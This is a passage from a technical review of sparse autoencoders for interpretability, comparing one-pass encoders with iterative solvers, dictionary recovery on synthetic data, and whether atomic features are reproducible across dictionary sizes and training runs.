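A one-pass encoder can compute the dot product minus the threshold, wⱼ · x − λ. The remaining sum is inhibition, in which each active latent lowers the values of others whose vectors point in a similar direction. If the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, the sum disappears, and an encoder whose rows equal the dictionary vectors gives exactly the optimal code. Otherwise each latent's value depends on the others, so finding the optimal code requires solving for all of them together.

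An encoder can sometimes build the inhibition into its weights. In the example of French and legal text, the −0.8 in the encoder row (1, −0.8) kept the "French" latent off for French legal text. But a fixed row makes the same adjustment for every input, and under superposition the right adjustment often depends on which other latents are on.

Suppose the three vectors 120 degrees apart are the directions of three sources, and at most two sources are on at a time, with non-negative strengths. Every activation then has exactly one correct code, but no single ReLU latent is on for exactly the inputs that contain its source. A given source is present in two of the three sectors between neighbouring vectors, or 240 degrees. A ReLU latent is on along one side of a straight line, which covers 180 degrees if the line passes through the origin. If activations are spread evenly over all angles, such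 a latent misses at least a quarter of the inputs that contain its source. Shifting the line to widen the region where the latent is on recovers some of them, but also turns the latent on for some inputs without the source.

Solvers that work on one activation at a time avoid this by taking many steps. A common one, FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), usually starts with every latent at zero and typically needs 100–300 steps. At each step it compares the reconstruction with the activation, raises the latents whose vectors point towards what is missing, then subtracts a small threshold from each latent and sets negative values to zero. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part stops raising the others. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a one-pass encoder can't make this adjustment because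 it computes all its latents at once.

Matching pursuit partly accounts for the overlap between latents, because it chooses each latent to fit what the earlier ones left over, but it never revises the earlier values. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and their sources have strengths of 1 and 0.5, two steps of matching pursuit give 1.3 and 0.32. FISTA would adjust both values together and, apart from shrinkage, get 1 and 0.5.

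### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is what the one-pass encoder loses by skipping this adjustment. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. The idea comes from statistical inference, and O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) brought it to SAEs in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*.

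They proved that the gap can't be zero under superposition if the encoder has to handle every code with up to K active sources, for any K of at least 2. The theorem assumes N sources in M dimensions, with M smaller than N but large enough for a better solver to recover the codes. The encoder's linear step produces N numbers, but these can vary in only M independent ways. The nonlinearity then acts on each number separately, so the encoder can't recover the right combination of sources for every input. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap or rule out an encoder that does well on a narrower distribution of codes.

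To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 sources in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They first trained encoders on the true codes, so that neither the dictionary nor the sparsity penalty could affect the results. An encoder with a 1,024-unit hidden layer achieved a correlation with the sources about 0.1 higher than the ordinary SAE encoder's. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the best codes came from starting with the SAE's code and optimising it for each input. When they supplied neither the codes nor the dictionary, sparse coding, which also optimises each code during training, achieved a correlation over 10% higher than the SAE's.

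The results on GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained a standard SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and an iterative sparse coder, each with 16,896 latents. A language model described 500 latents from each method, and a second copy used each description to predict where the latent would be active. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the sparse coder, and 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer. Although the sparse coder solves for its codes, it did no better than the standard SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor training.

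Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find structure that the language model can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider simple encoders overly restrictive. Their result shows that a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make latents harder to describe, but it doesn't test whether GPT-2 uses what those latents represent.

The worry is partly justified, because a ReLU latent reads the activation much as a linear probe does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluate the classical bound for iterative decoders and the bound that Garg and colleagues proved for linear ones, assuming a million concepts with 100 active at once and setting the unknown constants to 1. An iterative decoder then needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. Many language models have about 4,096 dimensions. If concepts are packed that densely, a one-pass encoder can't read them all accurately,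 but neither can a single linear step inside the model.

### The regions an encoder can pick out

Hindupur and colleagues ask which inputs can turn a latent on. They treat the encoder as a projection. Its linear step gives each latent a score, and its nonlinearity moves the list of scores to the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. For ReLU, the allowed codes have no negative values, and for TopK, they also have at most k positive values.

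The set that the encoder projects onto determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents, although JumpReLU isn't exactly a projection. A TopK latent must also have one of the k highest scores, so comparisons with the other latents divide its half of the space into smaller pieces. If the scores have no biases, whether the latent is active depends only on the activation's direction, not its length.

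Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on concepts that break their assumptions, starting with artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had trouble giving a cluster its own latent when no flat boundary separated it from the others. A TopK SAE used as many latents for low-dimensional clusters as for high-dimensional ones, and reconstructed the high-dimensional ones badly.

Their encoder, SpaDE, addresses both problems. It stores a point for each latent and scores the latent by the squared distance between that point and the activation, with closer points scoring higher. It then projects the scores onto the set of codes whose values are non-negative and sum to 1. A latent is active when its point is close enough to the activation compared with the other latents' points, so the region where it is active can have boundaries on every side, and the number of active latents can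 vary.

Suppose three clusters lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and SpaDE has a point at each. If SpaDE multiplies the squared distances by 2, the middle latent is on for values between −0.75 and 0.75 and off elsewhere. No ReLU latent can be on at 0 and off at both −1 and 1.

SpaDE also makes an assumption about the data, because its constraint suits clusters better than sums of many sources with varying strengths. The latent values must add up to 1, so a latent can't simply double when its concept is twice as strong. Hindupur and colleagues argue that no encoder is right for every kind of concept.

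#### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn this into exact conditions. They define a concept as the set of activations to which it applies. A ReLU latent that matches the concept exactly can exist if and only if the convex hull of the concept's activations stays clear of the hull of all the others, including that hull's edge. (These are hulls of activations. The ones in Dorrell's condition consist of latent values.)

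A group of latents can pick out concepts that a single latent can't, if we count the concept as present only when every latent in the group is on. Each latent can then rule out a different part of the remaining data, so the concept's hull only has to be free of other activations and of points that they approach arbitrarily closely. A cluster with others all around it meets this condition but not the one for a single latent. If the concept is instead the surrounding ring, it meets neither condition, however many ReLU latents the group has, because the ring's hull contains the cluster in the middle.

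The experiments match the theory for a surrounded cluster in two dimensions. In the same SAE, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405 and a group of seven reached 0.887. On image embeddings, the F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, rose from 0.446 with one latent to 0.768 with five. For the text concept of one-star reviews, it rose from 0.541 with one latent to 0.590 with three. Of 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with more than one latent.

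But for 12 of the 15, the best score from either kind of SAE came from a single TopK latent. Competition between latents can partly replace inhibition. In the example with three vectors in a plane, a TopK encoder with k = 2 and encoder biases of 0.5 turns on exactly the right latents for every activation of length up to 1 that contains two sources, although some of the latents' values are wrong.

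The conditions of Zhang and colleagues describe which latents could exist if we chose the encoder's weights freely, but training may produce quite different weights. The first letters of words are a good test because a linear probe for "starts with S", like a ReLU latent, has a flat boundary. A ReLU latent with the probe's weights would classify first letters about as well as the probe does, so the shape of its region doesn't stop an SAE from having such a latent.

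Even so, in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues rarely found a latent that closely matched the tokens beginning with a given letter. For each letter, they took the latent that was on for the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the tokens that began with that letter. The set of tokens it was on for was close to the set beginning with that letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also on for "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents generally seemed to represent a letter near the start of the token.

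This also somewhat changes how we should understand absorption. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with s, and a latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. That latent also responded to "estanding", so it wasn't just a narrower version of the latent for "s". For 99.99% of the latents that absorbed a letter, the absorbing latent and the letter's latent were each active on some token where the other was not. One stray token is enough to produce that result, so the better evidence is that half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents didn't start with the letter.

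The TopK encoder seems to contribute directly to the problem. On most of the tokens it missed, the missing latent had a positive score, but k other latents scored higher. A ReLU encoder with the same scores would have kept it active on those tokens.

### Recovering known sources

To measure how much of the error comes from the encoder, we can keep a trained SAE's dictionary, replace its codes with ones optimised by FISTA, and compare both sets of codes with the true ones, which we know only for synthetic data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations with an average of 60 sources active at a time. Their 16 settings combined four numbers of sources, from 3,072 to 12,288, with four levels of imbalance in source frequency, from equal frequencies to Zipf's law. Each SAE had one latent per source.

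The table gives results for equal frequencies. "Dictionary match" is the average cosine similarity between the learned vectors and the true directions, and the last two columns give the average correlation between the latents and their matched sources.

| SAE | Sources | Dictionary match | Encoder's codes | Optimised codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
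| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The encoder accounts for most of the gap between the SAE and the sources when the dictionary is good. The same change of codes also raised the variance explained by the smallest ReLU SAE from 66% to 89%. Better codes barely help if the dictionary is bad, because most sources have no latent that points in their direction.

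Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training in their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning). ConSDL uses FISTA to find the codes before every dictionary update. It then re-estimates the values of the active latents without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage, and it penalises latents that are active together and have very similar vectors. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where the six types of SAE in the comparison did much worse.

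#### An argument for blaming the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar exchange and drew a sharper conclusion. They were mainly interested in new combinations of familiar sources. In the training data, one chosen source occurred only with sources from one half of the list, and in the test data only with sources from the other half. An encoder could therefore learn to rely on accompanying sources that no longer occurred with the chosen source in the test.

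FISTA passed this test almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. When given an SAE's dictionary, it generally produced codes no closer to the sources than the encoder's, with correlations of about 0.15–0.4 for both. A method that used FISTA throughout training, and so learned its own dictionary, reached about 0.75–0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE fails because of its dictionary, not because of how it infers codes.

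That claim is stronger than the measurements support. In the smaller tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had about 90% of their latents on for each input, although only about a tenth of the sources were present. Their sparsity penalty was evidently far too weak, so we would expect these SAEs to learn a poor dictionary with any encoder.

The TopK SAE did enforce sparsity, and its dictionary was good when there were 100 sources, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. FISTA's codes on that dictionary correlated with the sources at about 0.87, even for new combinations. In another experiment with 100 sources, the correlation for the TopK encoder's codes never got much above 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder was the main problem there, as in the top rows of the table. An appendix to the paper also reports that replacing the SAE's encoder consistently improved the codes,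 particularly for new combinations.

With thousands of sources, every method that had to learn a dictionary failed, including the one that used FISTA throughout. But the larger tests used only 5,000 training activations with 10 active sources in each, so when there were 5,000 sources, each appeared about ten times. In the largest setting of Choi and colleagues, each source appeared in about 4,900 activations if all were equally common. The TopK SAE failed there too, so a lack of data can't fully explain why SAEs fail, though it may well be why the FISTA method failed.

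#### An argument about conditioning

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* divides the problem differently. A stable dictionary can still leave the codes undetermined, so it must also be well conditioned, and the encoder must be able to find the codes that the dictionary determines.

Restricted isometry would guarantee good conditioning but is intractable to check, so the paper relaxes it to combinations of latents that occur in the data. The relaxed condition requires the vectors of all latents that are on for either of two inputs to behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The paper proves that if two SAEs satisfy this condition, reconstruct nearly every activation well, and have enough variety in which latents occur together, then their dictionaries and codes are almost the same, up to order and sign. The result needs no assumption about sources, but for the same reason it can't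 establish that the shared dictionary is the true one.

The paper's experiments compare SAEs trained from different random starts. For each input, they measure how much the sets of active latents in two runs overlap, from 0 to 1. One of the SAEs tested is the modified TopK SAE with signed codes and a penalty on bad conditioning.

| How the codes were computed | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
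|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Matching pursuit on the same dictionary | 0.913 | 0.472 | 0.386 |
| New SAE with a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The encoder was clearly the obstacle on synthetic data, but on real activations the order reversed. The SAE with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the versions tested on both models, but its runs agreed less with each other. The paper attributes this to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility is that real activations can be split up in several almost equally good ways, and a more flexible encoder is freer to find different ones.

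The conditioning penalty also had a mixed effect. It improved the dictionary, but the encoder couldn't make use of the improvement. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the overlap of matching-pursuit codes from 0.398 to 0.472 but lowered that of the encoder's codes from 0.631 to 0.526.

### How a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary

The disagreement over whether to blame the dictionary or the encoder arises partly because the encoder has a different role during training than after it. Replacing the encoder after training measures only how well it infers codes for a fixed dictionary. During training, the encoder also influences the dictionary itself, because the dictionary is fitted to the codes the encoder produces.

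Suppose two sources have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder's rows equal those directions but include no inhibition. Each latent then responds fully to its own source and at 0.6 strength to the other. The dictionary can still reconstruct every activation, but only with vectors along (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), which are further apart than the sources to cancel the double counting. Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its source. If we keep this dictionary and replace the encoder with FISTA, the codes will be nearly optimal for the wrong vectors. We might then blame the dictionary, although it was the best one for the original encoder's codes.

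Training could fix the encoder in this case because, with two sources in two dimensions, some weights cancel the overlap. Under superposition, no weights cancel it for every input. The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore fit the hypothesis of Choi and colleagues that poor codes during training lead to poor dictionaries. In both papers, methods without an encoder learned better dictionaries, at least when there was enough data for the number of sources.

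But removing the encoder isn't enough on real activations. When Choi and colleagues trained 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M with FISTA and the L1 penalty alone, 9,767 latents were dead and the dictionary explained only 69% of the variance. Re-estimating the values without the L1 penalty brought every latent back into use and raised the variance explained to 92%, but 3,191 latents were near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed. In this case, shrinkage from the L1 penalty seems to have done at least as much harm as the encoder would have.

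Better inference also had opposite effects in the two papers that tested Pythia-160M and DINOv2. It made training runs agree more in *Beyond SAEs* and less in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The papers used different solvers and, on Pythia-160M, different layers and text. The five-step encoder is also still a trained network that can settle on different solutions. Nobody has yet determined which of these differences matters.

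#### What kind of data these tests used

All the synthetic tests use data close to the model of sparse, independent features. Choi and colleagues switched each source on independently and drew the directions at random. O'Neill and colleagues list their use of uncorrelated sources as a limitation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues chose the active sources at random, except for the combinations they held back.

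*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* generated synthetic codes by drawing independent Gaussian values and keeping only those largest in absolute value. About half of these were therefore negative. A TopK SAE can't produce negative codes, so it would have needed two latents for each source, but it had only one. This probably explains much of its poor result, in which matched vectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.94 once codes could be negative.

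Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues as another synthetic test in which SAEs failed to recover known features, and they drew their source directions the same way that study did.

Failures on such data are more informative than successes, because recovery should be easiest there. In a strict hierarchy, for example, absorption is optimal under the L1 penalty, so even a perfect solver would produce it. Closing the amortisation gap brings an SAE closer to the optimum of its objective, but whether this also brings it closer to the sources depends on the data.

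### Agreement between training runs as a substitute for truth

The true sources of real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues judge methods by whether different random starts lead to the same dictionary and codes. They have some evidence for this choice from synthetic data, where agreement between runs correlated with how well the results matched the truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes across their settings and methods.

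Disagreement between runs counts against recovery, since two different vectors can't both equal the same source's direction. But it is weak evidence unless the disagreement is large. If matched vectors from two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.84, at least one of them must have a similarity of 0.96 or less with any given source, and most people would still count 0.96 as a match. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the limit drops to 0.71.

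Agreement between runs doesn't imply that they recovered the sources. On dogs and labradors, every run that reached the optimum would learn the same two latents, one for labradors and one for all other dogs. The runs would agree perfectly, but none would have an accurate latent for "dog". The correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 come from data without hierarchies or correlated sources, where a method that finds the optimum can also be expected to find the sources. They don't show how closely agreement tracks recovery when the optimum doesn't match the sources.

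On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its codes had an average correlation of 0.78 between runs. These were 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six types of SAE, and 2% and 13% higher than the strongest competitor on each measure. All the models were small, with 768-dimensional activations, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

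Greater agreement mostly didn't come with latents that matched human labels better, although we might expect it to if it meant that more latents stood for real concepts. Choi and colleagues classified texts in 113 labelled tasks using only the single most informative latent. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL and the best SAEs both scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 small, ConSDL scored 0.74 and the best SAEs 0.75. ConSDL had a small lead on CLIP, one of the vision models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a modest advantage for codes from FISTA on Gemma-2-2B, with an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. But their classifier could combine all the latents, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether any single latent matched a concept.

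What the runs agree on also depends on the size of the dictionary. In CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 latents had one for golden retrievers. In a dictionary with 12,288, the closest matches to that latent were six narrower ones, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same broad latent at both sizes. ConSDL's runs agreed well at each size, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer the single retriever latent to the six narrower ones.

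## The case for a fixed set of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that as dictionaries grow, narrower latents should eventually stop replacing broad ones. In their theory, a network builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, or atoms, which are sources in the sense used so far. Larger SAEs should find more of these atoms while keeping the ones that smaller SAEs found. The theory keeps the sparse linear model but replaces independence with weaker conditions on how sources occur together.

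### A unique exact dictionary

The theory starts from one postulate. For every input x, the activation is exactly

f(x) = Az(x),

where A has M unit-length columns and the code z(x) is non-negative, with at most K entries above zero. There is no noise term.

The postulate also requires A to satisfy a lower restricted isometry, meaning that for some constant γ > 0, ‖Av‖ is at least γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This half of the restricted isometry condition is enough to ensure that each activation has only one code with K or fewer active atoms. It also rules out redundant directions. For example, if K is at least 2, a dictionary can't contain directions for "French" and "legal" as well as their sum.

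To be unique, the atoms must also be "rich". This means that every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Rich atoms can be strongly correlated, but they can't form hierarchies or exclusive categories, because some combinations would then never occur. If K is at least 2, no finite set of inputs can satisfy this condition, so it can only hold for an idealised, infinite set of possible texts.

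Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that satisfies the lower restricted isometry and reproduces every activation exactly, using at most k latents at a time. If the atoms are rich, k can't be below K. Another dictionary with M vectors and k = K must be the atomic dictionary in a different order. One with fewer than M vectors needs a k of at least 2K, so removing even one vector at least doubles the number of latents that some inputs need.

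The proof uses the fact that finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one. Because the atoms are rich, a single set of k competitor vectors must span the whole space of any K atoms. If k = K, the two spaces coincide, and comparing sets that share only one atom isolates that atom, as in the earlier argument about axes. A counting argument shows that a dictionary with fewer than M vectors needs k to be at least 2K, because if k were smaller, each atom could have a competitor vector of its own, which would take at least M vectors.

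Other exact dictionaries are possible if they sometimes use more than K latents. For example, tilting the "legal" vector away from "French" leaves the number of latents needed for French legal text unchanged but adds one for other legal text.

Peng and colleagues explain the theorem with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". If "sidewalk" is (1, 0) and "tree" is (0, 1), the new word is (1, 1), and it describes the usual view with one word instead of two. But describing a tree on its own now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is (−1, 0). Describing a sidewalk on its own takes "sidewalktree" and a third word, "notree", which is (0, −1). The invented word is therefore a good choice only if trees and sidewalks seldom appear separately.

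### Common atoms first

Trained SAEs are never exact, and they probably have fewer latents than there are atoms. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with m vectors, where m is less than M, that have a low squared error on a particular distribution of inputs. The dictionary must use at most K latents at a time, satisfy the lower restricted isometry, and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. (Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the isometry.)

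The theorem makes three assumptions about the distribution. First, exactly K atoms are on for every input. Second, whenever one atom is on, any other given atom is off with at least some fixed probability ρ. Third, for any set of atoms that are on, every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 is possible, with a probability density between two positive constants. Atoms can therefore be correlated, but an atom can't always have the same strength, and one atom's strength can't determine another's.

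Let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all atoms after the m most common. By the theorem, the dictionary recovers the direction and activity of every atom whose frequency is at least C·T(m), to any chosen accuracy short of perfect. The constant C depends on that accuracy but not on m or M.

This is because keeping the m most common atoms gives an error at most proportional to T(m), so a near-optimal dictionary can't do much worse. If an atom is much more common than T(m), the dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it. Comparing those inputs then isolates the atom, because every other atom is absent from some of them.

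This guarantee covers few atoms. If atom frequencies fall as a power of rank, with an exponent α above 1, the number of atoms covered grows with the dictionary size m as m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, it grows as the square root of m, so doubling the dictionary covers only about 41% more atoms. Zipf's law has an exponent of 1, just outside this range.

The constant C is an even bigger limitation. For K = 8, the value constructed in the proof exceeds 10¹⁹⁰, even with the most favourable values for everything else. Since no frequency exceeds 1, the atoms left out would have to be extraordinarily rare for the theorem to apply. The theorem supports the idea that common atoms come first, but it can't be used to work out how large a real SAE has to be.

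Simulations gave much better results than the proof guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated data that satisfy the postulate by construction, using 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions with eight active at a time. They trained TopK SAEs of several sizes with k = 8. At a power-law exponent of 1.6, an average of 94–96% of the latents at each size matched a latent in every larger SAE, with an activity correlation of at least 0.8.

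### Parents and children

Under Theorem 2, "dog" and "labrador" can't both be atoms, because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Theorem 3 covers this case for families of one parent and two children. It assumes that exactly one child is on whenever the parent is on, and that each child has at least a fixed chance of being the one that is on. It also assumes that different families sometimes occur without each other and that strengths vary as freely as in Theorem 2. Under these assumptions, a dictionary recovers the activity of all three members of every family that is common enough.

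The earlier argument for correlated sources couldn't separate a concept from one that always accompanies it. Theorem 3 separates them by elimination. The inputs containing "dog" have only "dog" in common, which identifies its latent. The inputs containing "labrador" have both "dog" and "labrador" in common, which identifies two latents, and the one that isn't "dog" must be "labrador".

This determines when each latent is on but not the direction of the child. Suppose an activation is 0.6a + 0.4b, where a is the direction of "dog" and b is the direction of its child, "labrador". The vectors a and b − 0.5a give the same activation with the code (0.8, 0.4). Both latents are still on for the same inputs, so reconstruction does not favor b over b − 0.5a.

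### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time. They set k to 32 for sizes up to 4,096, 64 for sizes from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. The loss had no L1 penalty.

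The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues matched latents one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their dictionary vectors. At size 4,096, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match in every larger SAE. When they instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the latents' activity, the shares were 60% and 66%. The theory also predicts that common latents will persist more often than rare ones, and at the larger sizes they were clearly more likely to.

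A latent can be reproducible at one dictionary size and still disappear at a larger one. At size 512, 92% of the Gemini latents had a match in an SAE trained from a different random start, but only 59% had one in every larger SAE. So at least about a third of the latents were reproducible but had no match in some larger SAE. Peng and colleagues call such latents molecules, meaning directions that combine several atoms. For example, one latent at size 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents at size 131,072.

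A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for telling atoms from molecules. The fully absorbed labrador vector, with equal parts of a and b, has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either atom. A latent can also keep its direction while its activity changes. The table covers the Gemini latent for "starts with a". The second column gives the weight of the largest SAE's "a" direction in the latent's dictionary vector, and the others give the share of words with each prefix that activated the latent.

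| SAE size and k | Weight on "a" | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 0.91 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, k = 32 | 0.92 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072, k = 128 | 1 (by definition) | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This latent's direction hardly changes, but at size 2,048 the latent misses most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", which have their own latents.

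Peng and colleagues call this loss and return of a broad latent "mesoscale feature splitting". For example, an SAE with one latent for pets uses it for all of them. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog". But the SAEs in the table differ in k as well as in size, and when they raised k to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The return of broad latents is therefore weak evidence that size alone has an effect.

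They also searched for single latents that matched labels in three hierarchies: the opening letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of species. The average F1 was highest at size 65,536 or 131,072 at every level, so large SAEs did not lose broad categories as they gained narrow ones. The city results came from embedding a question such as "what continent is [city] in". Without the question, SAEs of every size failed to detect the continent reliably.

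Peng and colleagues tested whether the same atoms appear in different data by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionary vectors had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Usually about 1% of the PCA directions matched, and never more than 15%.

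PCA is a weak baseline here because a small change in the data can rotate directions that have similar variance. K-means, which groups similar texts into clusters, would be a better comparison because clusters for common subjects might also reappear in different data. Peng and colleagues used K-means only to compare sizes. One of the five mixtures also contained all the texts in the other four, which makes some overlap more likely.

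### Training runs that disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and paired the latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and dictionary vector both matched those of the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

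Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

A falling share of matches in larger SAEs is consistent with the atomic theory, which guarantees recovery only for the most common atoms. The number of matches should still rise, and it did for Gemini. Pairs of SAEs with different random starts shared 470 of 512 latents, 3,564 of 4,096, and 17,856 of 32,768. But because the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero, almost any amount of disagreement is compatible with the theorem. Paulo and Belrose also found that although the most frequent latents were shared and the rarest weren't, many unshared latents were more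 frequent than the typical shared one, which fits the theory less well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but they lay in lower-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that runs often find different axes for the same space. This fits the idea that SAEs find a stable core of important features. But in the unstable subspaces, either training fails to find the atoms or the conditions that would make them unique don't hold. Some of the instability may also come from the one-pass encoder, since Choi and colleagues got more agreement by solving for each code.

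More training data also makes SAEs more alike. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B that met Paulo and Belrose's standard.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
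| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the SAEs trained on 500 million, so it gave little indication that most latents would still change. It is unclear how high the agreement percentages could be, because even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens from different random starts would probably disagree on many latents. The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the starting weights were different. If the SAEs did share starting weights, part of the agreement comes from those weights.

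Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge to the same features, but they assume that the features are identifiable and that training finds the optimum. The theorem therefore can't help decide whether a unique set of features exists.

### Choosing the number of active latents

The recovery principle assumes that the dictionary allows as many active latents as there are active atoms. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE can otherwise mix correlated sources. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on generated data with an average of 11 active sources. At 11, the SAE learned the sources exactly. At 5, the mixing affected every latent, particularly those for common sources. At 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

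The errors depended on how the sources were correlated. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 added some of a positively correlated source to a latent's vector and subtracted some of a negatively correlated one. Feature hedging produces the same pattern, but in this test the cause was too few active latents.

No one knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, and the evidence doesn't point to a single value. Raising k to 128 kept the small Gemini SAEs from losing parent latents, but at size 4,096 it also lowered the share of latents that persisted in every larger SAE, from 73% to 59%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that random starts agreed less as k increased. One possible explanation is that a small dictionary lacks many of the atoms in each input, so a k that suits a large dictionary forces a small one to use latents it doesn't need.

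According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues propose choosing k so that dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular. Among the Gemini latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at size 32,768 with k = 64 to 0.01 at size 131,072 with k = 128. We would expect this drop if the latents for narrow prefixes no longer contained the direction of the broad prefix. But the test would be misleading if the network itself gives related concepts similar directions.

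### A cost for activity or a limit on active latents

Dorrell proves that no latent in an optimal solution turns on only when another is on. Peng and colleagues prove that near-optimal dictionaries recover both parent and child features, such as "dog" and "labrador". Both results can hold because they use different objectives. Dorrell's has an L1 penalty, so shifting part of "dog" into the labrador vector always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but don't penalize activity below that limit, so the same shift has no benefit as long as both latents can be on.

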